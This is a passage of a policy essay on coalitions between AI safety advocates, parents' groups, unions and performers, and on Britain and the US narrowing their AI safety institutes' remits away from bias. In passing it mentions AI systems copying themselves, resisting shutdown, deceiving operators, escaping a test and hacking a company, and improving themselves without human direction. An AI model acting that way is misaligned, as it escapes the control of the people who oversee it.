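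A milder and more plausible suspicion is that campaigners hope parents who join over chatbots will later support limits on frontier models. A rule about parental permission does nothing to control a superintelligence, so a group that feared extinction above all would gain little from the Florida bill except allies. Parents are entitled to know about such recruitment. It would be co-optation only if the campaigners did nothing serious for children, but Kremer's delegation put pressure on the one politician who could bring the bill to a vote.

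Encode is more open about combining the causes. It describes its coalition as family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, used to work for the Center for AI Safety's political arm and was central to passing SB 53. Encode's work for children predates the chatbot bills of 2026, since it helped lead the 2025 letter from child safety groups against the moratorium on state laws.

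### OpenAI's money

The clearest case of co-optation involved OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure to restore the lost protections, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026 the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required age checks and banned advertising aimed at children, among other protections. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign.

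The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child safety organisations to endorse its proposals. It did not tell them that OpenAI's lawyers had founded it. It also did not tell them that OpenAI provided all its funding, as Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports. At least two organisations withdrew when they found out. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had already discovered the connection and declined to join. Wilkins quotes him in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* as saying, "I don't want OpenAI to write their own rules".

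In March, EPIC (2026) and a coalition of child safety and technology groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. Their letter cited OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. That figure indicates how many vulnerable people the chatbot's replies could affect, but it doesn't measure how many have been harmed.

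Transformer reported in spring 2026 that Common Sense Media had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for $10 million a year to fund a new institute on AI safety for children. Unlike the coalition's recruits, Common Sense Media knew whose money it was seeking. But if the institute relied on those companies for its budget, it would risk losing funding whenever it criticised their products.

OpenAI later supported SB 1119. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) wrote for the company that the law builds partly on its work on the ballot measure, and welcomed that teenagers could keep features such as ChatGPT's memory. A sceptic could conclude that the company got rules it could accept, but the law also includes audits and possible liability, so the campaigners who refused OpenAI's earlier terms may have gained something by refusing. Companies are still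 trying to shape such laws elsewhere. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes efforts to word state bills so that they exempt key products.

### What parents' groups have given in return

AI safety groups reached the third step on the scale of reciprocation, which is shared work or money. The Center for AI Safety helped create Humans First, and Encode has spent staff time on child safety campaigns. The Future of Life Institute is paying for advertisements about children and has agreed to help train crisis counsellors in Florida.

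Parents' and children's groups have reached the second step on extinction, a joint signature. Common Sense Media signed the September 2026 letter on catastrophic risks, and some parents' groups signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Bereaved parents also appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly that month. These groups gave real support in return, since a children's charity can lose supporters by talking about human extinction, but it took much less effort than a year of lobbying on superintelligence would.

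A parents' group would go further if it made a concession, such as withholding support for a children's bill until the bill also covered models that companies use only internally. This would be harder for parents than refusing the trade Garcia has already ruled out, because more children could be harmed while the bill was delayed.

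## Alliances with unions, performers and artists

Actors, writers and musicians complain that AI companies copy their work, faces and voices without asking. Unions fear that employers will use AI to monitor or replace workers. These concerns don't depend on a belief in superintelligence, but unions and performers have backed several of the safety camp's campaigns since 2024, beginning with a California bill that dealt mainly with catastrophes.

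### Hollywood and SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against disasters such as pandemics and severe cyberattacks. Developers would have had to share their safety plans with the state's attorney general and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they could have been liable for harm. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill.

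In September 2024, after the bill had passed both houses, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, which has 160,000 members, asked Governor Newsom to sign it. Its letter cited harm that deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses had already done to members. The letter appeared in The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024), along with letters from two women's groups. The National Organization for Women (NOW) argued that the dangers experts warned about would "disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". Fund Her, which helps progressive women win office, feared that guardrails would come too late once a company had built an "independent thinking AI".

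SAG-AFTRA's argument for SB 1047 was incomplete because deepfake pornography shows that people abuse the tools companies release, but not that a future model could help start a pandemic. The bill also would not have stopped the deepfakes. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, gave a better reason when she told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. People can share that aim without having an opinion about whether AI could cause extinction.

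On 24 September, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published their own letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). They thanked Newsom for signing two laws the week before that regulate digital replicas of performers, and wrote that SB 1047 was about "protecting everyone".

The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reports that, according to a person in touch with the signatories, one of them wrote the letter. If so, the safety groups did not simply hand famous people a text to sign. The union's leaders were also committed. Its president and 12 national board members signed, and the union had never before campaigned for an AI bill outside its own industry. The 18 other AI bills it was following that year were mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright.

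The comedian Adam Conover supported the bill. He dismissed much of the talk about a "robot uprising" as "fluff and BS and marketing", but he thought the billionaires who run the industry were creating real risks. His opinion of the hype is close to Bender's, so his support is a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement.

### What each side gained

Opposition to deepfakes gave performers and safety advocates a reason to lobby together. On 19 September, the National Association of Voice Actors and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote to Governor Newsom (Ayrapetyan and Friedlander, 2024, *Governor Newsom Time for AI to progress*). They praised him for signing a law against election deepfakes and asked him to sign SB 1047 and AB 2013 as well. AB 2013, on training data transparency, could help a voice actor find out whether a company had used recordings of actors.

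Newsom signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047, so the performers gained more that September than the safety advocates did. Much of that gain came from the performers' own efforts. The Verge credits SAG-AFTRA as a driving force behind the two replica laws, which built on terms the union had won in its 2023 strike.

The safety advocates gained allies with influence over Governor Gavin Newsom. The director J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign, and Jane Fonda had fought oil drilling alongside him. The sponsors of SB 1047 also won union support. Their summary in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* lists the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions among the supporters, along with more than 180 artists. Newsom vetoed the bill, but the performers' union SAG-AFTRA still signed a text with safety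 groups 18 months later.

Even before the veto, some of the stars felt that Newsom had "played them". They suspected him of signing the replica laws with great fanfare so that people would think he had signed every AI bill the performers cared about. This reversed the distraction charge, since a remedy for a present harm had supposedly drawn attention from the risk of catastrophe. Nobody has shown that Newsom planned this, though he had said publicly that he needed to separate "demonstrable" risks from hypothetical ones because he couldn't "solve for everything".

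The outcome also weakens Hanna's complaint that SB 1047 crowded out other AI policy. California passed more than 40 AI bills in 2024, on subjects from election misinformation to AI-generated child pornography. The industry resisted none of the other bills on Newsom's desk as strongly, so SB 1047 may even have drawn lobbyists' attention away from them.

### The closed meeting in New Orleans

The Future of Life Institute tried to build a broader and more lasting alliance in 2026. On 4 March it published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, the result of a closed meeting at a New Orleans hotel. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 people attended, and that none knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Nguyen places the meeting in early January, but the institute's own conference page, which is more likely to be right,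 gives the dates as 26 to 28 January.

The conference page lists staff of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, alongside bereaved parents, clergy and researchers from the conservative Heritage Foundation. It also lists people from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the privacy group EPIC. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, the organiser of the letters against preemption, introduced the group there as one that considered tensions between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" "counterproductive for both sides".

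The institute invited nobody from the AI industry because, as Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen, corporate interests come to dominate any meeting they attend. In 2017 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had endorsed the 23 principles for AI that the institute drew up at a conference in Asilomar. By 2026 the institute was treating such people as opponents, as critics such as Maréchal had demanded of anyone who warns about AI.

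It is less clear who wrote the declaration. The institute wrote the preamble. The coalition wrote the rest at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the institute's press release (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*). Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the declaration but could not attend the meeting. The organisers introduced the declaration at the end of the conference, according to Richardson's *Keep the Future Human*, an account from the G20 Interfaith Forum. None of these accounts shows how much the unions changed the text.

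Even the least popular position was approved by 94 per cent of those present. That is high for a group that ranged from progressive organisers to allies of Steve Bannon. But participants said that Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had invited them, so he could have left out people who were likely to object.

### What the declaration offers workers and artists

AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34 principles, while the press release and the final text have 33. The conference page prints one principle twice, which probably explains the difference. The principles fall under five themes:

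- **Keeping humans in charge** (7 principles): the conditional ban on superintelligence that the institute had called for in 2025, off-switches for powerful systems, and no AI that copies itself or resists shutdown
- **Avoiding concentration of power** (6): no monopolies or bailouts, widely shared prosperity, and democratic support for major changes to work
- **Protecting the human experience** (7): tests of chatbots before release, labels on AI-generated content, and no design that causes addiction
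- **Human agency and liberty** (6): no legal personhood for AI, and control over personal data
- **Responsibility and accountability for AI companies** (7): liability for developers, and criminal penalties for some executives

The first theme contains most of what safety advocates want. Workers benefit mainly from the second theme, and artists from the labels, which would make it harder to pass off an AI-generated song as a person's work. The right to delete personal data from training sets might help an actor whose face a company has used, but it would do little for a novelist, because a novel is not personal data and the declaration doesn't mention copyright.

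The AFL-CIO, which represents 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers, had already published its own demands in October 2025. *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025) lists eight priorities.

| Subject | AFL-CIO principles | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing AI at work | Employers negotiate with unions | Changes to work need democratic support |
| Lost jobs | Advance notice, income support, retraining | Shared prosperity, with no specific measures |
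| Creative work | Consent and payment before companies train AI on it | Labels on AI content, rights over personal data |
| Discrimination | A ban on automated decisions that exclude people by race, gender, age or disability | Not mentioned |
| Decisions by AI | Human review and a right of appeal | Human authority to override AI |
| Harm | Liability, with significant financial penalties | Liability, with criminal penalties in some cases |
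| Superintelligence | Not mentioned | Prohibited until it is safe and has public support |

The two documents agree most on liability, openness and human control over automated decisions. The declaration is otherwise much vaguer about work than the unions are, and it never mentions unions or collective bargaining. According to Richardson, participants in New Orleans did discuss strengthening unions and algorithms that affect employment and lending. The organisers may have left these subjects out so that conservatives would sign, although no organiser has said so.

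The AFL-CIO's principles do not mention extinction, but some of its leaders describe AI in similar terms. At the principles' launch, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California federation that had backed SB 1047, called unregulated AI an "existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". The federation also used the term "AI safety" for the rules it wanted on AI at work. Allies who both ask for "AI safety" may therefore find later that one wanted limits on workplace surveillance while the other wanted limits on superintelligence.

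The unions could reach Republicans without the safety camp. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, urged the Trump administration to build the AFL-CIO's principles into federal policy and purchasing (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*). Weingarten told Nguyen that teachers might have been able to push child safety alone, but that an alliance with other unions, churches and some political opponents would put more pressure on lawmakers.

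### Who signed and who stayed away

The American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA signed the declaration, as did Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute also signed, but the AFL-CIO itself did not. Nguyen's article at first listed the whole federation as a signatory, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, and later carried a correction.

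Meredith Whittaker's signature is the most surprising. She co-founded the AI Now Institute and had called the danger of extinction a "ghost story", yet she endorsed a declaration that would prohibit superintelligence. She may not have changed her mind, since the declaration never mentions extinction and devotes a whole theme to the concentration of power, which she has long criticised. In the PDF version, the Future of Life Institute also asks signatories to agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. Her signature therefore shows that she is willing to appear beside safety advocates, but not that she shares their forecast.

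The Center for AI and Digital Policy also signed. But as of May 2026, the Future of Life Institute's long list of endorsers did not include the AI Now Institute, Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League or Data & Society. Gebru, Bender and Hanna were also missing. EPIC and the ACLU were not on the list either, although the conference page listed members of their staff.

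Neither institute seems to have published a reply to the declaration, and Bender and Hanna don't seem to have either. The closest is the May 2026 podcast on which Hanna and Maréchal mocked the movement's "pro-human" label. Their wider views suggest why they might refuse to sign. Someone who thinks superintelligence will never exist could see a ban on it as harmless, but could also think the ban helps advertise the companies' fantasy.

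The AI Now Institute already had its own coalition, the People's AI Action Plan, which it helped to launch with more than 90 organisations in July 2025 in response to President Trump's plan for AI. The institute's announcement covers workers, patients, children, air and water. The coalition includes several unions, but not the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety or Encode. At least nine of its members, including the teachers' federation and Public Citizen, also signed the declaration.

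Members of both alliances also signed the letter on workers that the Economic Policy Institute and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute helped organise in spring 2026.

| Organisation | People's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Letter on workers, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Federation of Teachers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public Citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SEIU | Yes | No | Yes |
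| AFL-CIO | No | Tech Institute only | Yes |
| SAG-AFTRA | No | Yes | No |
| Data & Society | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI Now Institute | Yes | No | No |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | Yes | No | No |
| Encode | No | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | No | Yes | Yes, after delivery |

Unions and consumer groups worked with both AI safety advocates and ethics critics, but the best-known organisations on each side mostly avoided each other's projects. The main exception is the letter on workers sent to Congress, which Data & Society and Encode both signed.

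The letter's signatories praised bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better data on the labour market. They also asked a new commission of House Democrats to listen to members who know about workers' rights.

The Future of Life Institute signed the letter late, and the Economic Policy Institute recorded its signature on 7 May. That was too late to impress legislators who had already read the letter, but it could still impress the other signatories. The Future of Life Institute had reason to want that, since one of its employees works on building coalitions with labour. By signing, it also publicly committed itself to rules on workplace surveillance and discrimination that its own declaration leaves out. The delay may have been only administrative, but the Future of Life Institute has yet to show the unions that it would help write such a letter.

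### The coalition and Team Human

The institute later helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a permanent body of more than 50 organisations. The coalition's five areas of work include coordinating policy, designing safer and more open AI systems, and testing messages that move people "from concern to action". Its steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, the Canadian research institute Mila, the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact. No union sits on the committee, so labour has less formal influence in the coalition than its place in the declaration might suggest.

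The Center for AI Safety turned to online video makers, who also have reason to fear AI copies of themselves. Its 2026 campaign, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, claims the support of creators who together have more than 300 million subscribers, including the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. On its website, the campaign asks how many artists will have to compete with "copies of themselves", and also raises scams, deepfakes, surveillance and human extinction. Its only demand is to slow down AI through international agreements.

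This comes closer to co-optation than the declaration does. A slowdown would not pay an illustrator whose drawings are already in a training set or remove the deepfake tools that people use today. It might give lawmakers time to deal with both, but the campaign doesn't ask them to. But the demand and the fear of extinction behind it are clear to anyone who reads the page. The creators also gave their own reasons for signing. One wanted to fight misinformation, another to protect the environment, and a third cited AI models that had escaped a test and hacked a company.

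### Shared work, but no concession

Performers and unions have reached the third step on the four-step scale of reciprocation, shared work. SAG-AFTRA campaigned for a bill that had no specific benefits for its members, and Weingarten helped to draft the declaration. The Future of Life Institute has invested in the relationship by employing a labour organiser. The ethics camp has gone less far. Whittaker and the Center for AI and Digital Policy reached the second step with their signatures, but the AI Now Institute and Gebru's institute took no part in the declaration.

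Nobody has clearly reached the fourth step. The Future of Life Institute made a real sacrifice by giving up its association with the executives who had endorsed its 2017 principles, but it kept its demand for a ban on superintelligence. The AFL-CIO also kept its priorities. It signed the letter on workers in its own name but left the declaration to its Tech Institute.

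## Governments that adopted and then dropped the full spectrum of AI risk

In the autumn of 2023, the American and British governments made it official policy to address present and future AI harms together. Each announced an AI safety institute and defined safety to include both biased decisions and catastrophes. By the middle of 2025, both had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and research on discrimination had become a much smaller part of official plans.

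### Kamala Harris in London

On 1 November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice president, spoke at the American embassy in London before joining the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the White House transcript, she began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons. She said that people call these threats existential because they could endanger the existence of humanity, and that the threats "demand global action".

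Harris then turned to threats that already cause harm and that "also feel existential" to many people. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and about the family of a young father wrongly jailed because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities and institutions.

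Her definition included both concerns and ranked neither above the other. The policies she described also covered both. The government would collect reports of unsafe AI in hospitals, and developers would have to give it the results of their safety tests. A new US AI Safety Institute would set standards for testing models.

Harris's use of "existential" came closer to replacing concern about future disasters with concern about present harms. A court can release the jailed father, though it can't give him back the years he lost. If the word also covers his case, it no longer refers only to the irreversible disasters that safety advocates want governments to treat separately. She said only that such harms feel existential to the people who suffer them, not that they are as large as those disasters. But both of her examples of extreme danger involved people misusing AI, and she never mentioned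 a system that escapes human control.

Harris also gave little explanation of why the two kinds of harm belong together. She came closest when she said that without strong oversight, some technology companies put profit before their customers, the safety of communities and the stability of democracies. That resembles Brauner and Chan's argument about competition without accountability. Otherwise she only listed the harms in her full spectrum, so a later government could drop one kind without having to refute an argument for addressing both.

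### Britain's first remit and the people outside the summit

Britain's AI Safety Institute had a similarly broad remit. When it launched the institute in November 2023, the UK government promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas that the first tests would probably cover:

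- abilities that could help criminals or people seeking weapons
- effects on society, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, loss of privacy and psychological harm
- safeguards that users can break
- loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

The minister responsible, Michelle Donelan, acknowledged in the foreword that some risks already harm people and others are "more contentious". She quoted the codebreaker I. J. Good, who wrote that it is sometimes worthwhile "to take science fiction seriously". That May, Mittelstadt and Wachter had warned readers against science fiction.

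The institute would study only the most advanced AI, so its remit was narrower than it looked. It could test whether a leading chatbot gave women worse advice, but a simple program that scores benefit claims would probably fall outside its remit. The institute also had no power to regulate companies or stop a release.

Unions and campaigners had already complained that the summit neglected such programs. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group organised the letter, and Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced it on their behalf in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the AFL-CIO.

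They called the summit "a closed door event" that focused too much on speculation about remote existential risks. They wrote that the companies that built the systems were now trying to shape the rules, while algorithms were firing workers and judging loan applicants by their postcodes. The Open Rights Group added that automated decisions by British public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias on a massive scale.

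The letter's signatories also linked present and future harms, arguing that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Safety advocates usually made this connection to draw attention to future risks, whereas these critics used it to argue for starting with present ones. They wanted the communities most exposed to AI to have an "equal seat at the table", but they did not ask Sunak to abandon the subject of future danger.

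The institute's remit met part of this complaint by including discrimination, but it did little about who took part in decisions. The government described the institute's advisory board as industry heavyweights in fields from national security to computer science. The department planned to draw on work by outside bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and it suggested a way for the public to report harms. Neither measure gave unions or civil rights groups any authority over the institute's priorities, so they had no vote when a later government dropped discrimination as a subject.

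### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

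In the same press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the staff had "always focussed on". As a description of the official remit, that contradicts the department's 2023 paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of the first tests.

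Kyle may have been right about the institute's daily work. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired it from the start, said it had always concentrated on security. The Center for Data Innovation, which wanted the government to promote AI adoption instead, also thought the institute had mainly studied extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats. But if they were right, the full-spectrum policy looks worse, because Britain would have dropped a commitment it had barely begun to carry out.

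In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, meaning checks that AI is safe and responsible. A government can reasonably divide risks between teams, and Bristow and colleagues had recommended something similar. As Kyle described them, however, neither programme would require a public body to test the most advanced models for discrimination, which was the plan in the 2023 paper.

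The new remit leaves out the harm that institutions do when they use AI as they intended, such as an employer's program that rejects applicants unfairly. Such harm usually involves no criminal, and a security agency is badly suited to finding it. The remit doesn't separate present harms from future ones. The institute took on more work against fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms, and it also kept the safety camp's main concern, since Kyle warned both the committee and Parliament of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

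The timing suggests diplomatic pressure but doesn't prove it. Days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had called for less regulation, and neither the United States nor Britain had signed the summit's declaration on responsible AI (Fortune, 2025). Britain also had domestic reasons. In its press release, the government promised to "unleash economic growth" and announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services.

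### What Washington deleted

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Three days later he signed his own, which called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

The change reached researchers through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2023 NIST had invited outside organisations to join a research consortium, and more than 280 joined. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) listed 17 kinds of expertise the agency wanted, including "AI Safety", "Responsible AI" and "AI Fairness".

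In March 2025 the agency sent members a new agreement. According to a *Wired* report cited in Smith (2025), *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*, the agreement removed all three phrases from the list of expected skills and told researchers to give priority to "reducing ideological bias". The old agreement had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in a model's answers. The new one kept the word "bias" but used it to mean political slant.

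NIST's public notices show the same change of vocabulary. In 2023 the agency wanted measurements that would promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In May 2026 it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, and the matching sentence in its notice (NIST, 2026) refers only to the "development and use of AI". The notice cites Trump's 2025 order as part of its authority. The AI Safety Institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

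The work changed less than the language used to describe it. The renamed center still evaluates frontier models, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. When NIST announced the consortium's new direction, it said it was restarting a group on chemical and biological security. Another group will write templates for documenting models and data, similar to Mitchell and Gebru's model cards.

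A third group has "bias" in its title, "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations". It will work with a research agency of the US intelligence services on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on models. Its stated goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. This might improve analysts' reports, but it doesn't help tenants rejected by screening programs.

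According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the amended agreement lets members describe the consortium publicly only in a fixed statement that mentions "innovative and secure development and use of AI". Members must also submit outside publications, such as opinion articles, to the agency for clearance. An ethics group that relies on public criticism would give up more by joining than a company would.

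| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Official scope in 2023 | Misuse, effects on society, weak safeguards, loss of control | "Full spectrum", with safety and fairness among the skills wanted |
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 |
| Discrimination | Outside the institute's focus, left to other programmes | Fairness removed from the skills wanted, "ideological bias" made a priority |
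| Weapons | Kept | Kept, with a chemical and biological group restarted in 2026 |
| Loss of control | Kept as a stated concern | Not the subject of any of the consortium's six groups |

Britain kept one camp's concerns and dropped the other's, while the US government rejected much of the language both camps used. The American case supports Merve Hickok's warning that a politician who dismisses AI safety may also dismiss rules against discrimination. But it doesn't show that the shared label caused the damage, because an administration that considered fairness research ideological would probably have cut it even if nobody had called it safety.

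### Who defended the abandoned half

In Britain, objections to the government dropping its focus on bias came mainly from groups that study AI's effects on society or campaign about them. LBC reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* described wider fears of a shift from safety to national security. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing", according to UKTN (2025).

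The AI Now Institute's objection, in a statement by Khlaaf, did not mention bias. She welcomed signs that the renamed government institute might investigate the dangers of using frontier AI in defence, where an adversary could exploit a model's weaknesses or extract sensitive data from it. But she feared that superficial checks would lead to military systems being approved before they were ready, and she wanted the evaluators kept independent of industry. A safety researcher could share these concerns, which suggests that "security" could have been common ground if the camps had trusted the people doing the testing.

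American researchers defended the study of bias as science. Smith, who leads a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, cited an experiment in which she and her colleagues gave ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. Replies to varieties other than standard American or British English showed 9 per cent less comprehension and were 25 per cent worse for demeaning content. In another study, only 16 per cent of AI-generated pictures of financial analysts included women, who hold about 44 per cent of those jobs in the United States. Researchers can measure such disparities without a political programme, though people can disagree about how to respond to them.

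In March 2025, more than 200 researchers signed *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, a letter urging governments to keep basing policy on research into AI bias and discrimination. Hendrix (2025), in *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, places the letter in the context of the Trump administration's withdrawal of protections. The signatories pointed out that in 2020 Trump's first administration had made fairness and non-discrimination a principle for regulating AI.

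The letter brought the two camps closer than most of the joint texts of 2023 to 2026. Gebru, Hanna and Algorithmic Justice League founder Joy Buolamwini signed it. From the safety side, so did Yoshua Bengio and Remmelt Ellen of AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering safety research. The letter contains no claims about superintelligence and no requests that would reduce the risk of extinction, so Bengio was defending the ethics camp's concerns for their own sake.

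The letter counts as a joint signature, the second step on the scale of reciprocation. Everyone signed in a personal capacity, so it did not commit any safety organisation to anything. It also did not require Gebru or Hanna to concede anything, because it concerned their own field.

Bengio also led the first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, which covered both harm from bias and the possibility that advanced AI might escape control. The letter's signatories cited the report as evidence about bias, while the minister, Kyle, cited it only on the risks from the models themselves, which he told Parliament to take seriously.

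Safety organisations had less reason to resist the British change than the American one. Kyle kept the institute's work on weapons and loss of control, and a campaigner who feared extinction could even welcome its narrower focus. The American administration deleted "AI Safety" and "AI Fairness" from the same list, which gave both safety organisations and ethics critics reason to object.

### The Manchester Compact

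Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, made loss of control over AI central to British policy. On 29 November the leaders of the AI Security Institute warned him in a letter that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction.

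Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
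4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

None of the four guardrails mentions bias or discrimination, although all of them could apply to both. A rule requiring developers to be open about risks could make them publish error rates for different groups, and an independent expert could check a hiring program. But the compact leaves "risks" undefined. The AI Security Institute will propose the international standards meant to give the compact substance, and the government told the institute in 2025 not to focus on bias. The first guardrail also raises the ethics camp's old question about alignment, which is whose wishes count when AI does "what we want".

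Present harm did influence Burnham's policy, through a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had made it possible, though the investigation was still under way. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that the AI minister advised people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks. The government announced another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That money could protect benefit claimants from a hacker, but not from a faulty decision by the department's own software, the kind of harm that ruined the Dutch families.

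The institute's warning gives Burnham a reason to include such decisions. Brauner and Chan had used the same point about unreliable design to connect a biased health-care program with the risk of extinction. The British government now accepts the point but applies it to only one of those two problems.

Burnham also needs other governments to agree, above all that of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. Trump's position has moved, though not steadily. He signed the 2025 order against barriers to AI, and that December he signed another against state AI laws. In September 2026, four months after NIST removed "safety" from its consortium's name, he joined AI executives at the White House to sign a voluntary safety standard.

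The standard suggests that Washington might accept an agreement on dangerous models if it remained voluntary. Washington has not shifted similarly on discrimination, which American policy still treats largely as ideology. British negotiators who want Trump's signature before the summit in November 2027 therefore have a reason to leave discrimination out. The unions and civil rights groups that protested before Bletchley would have to persuade them to put it back.
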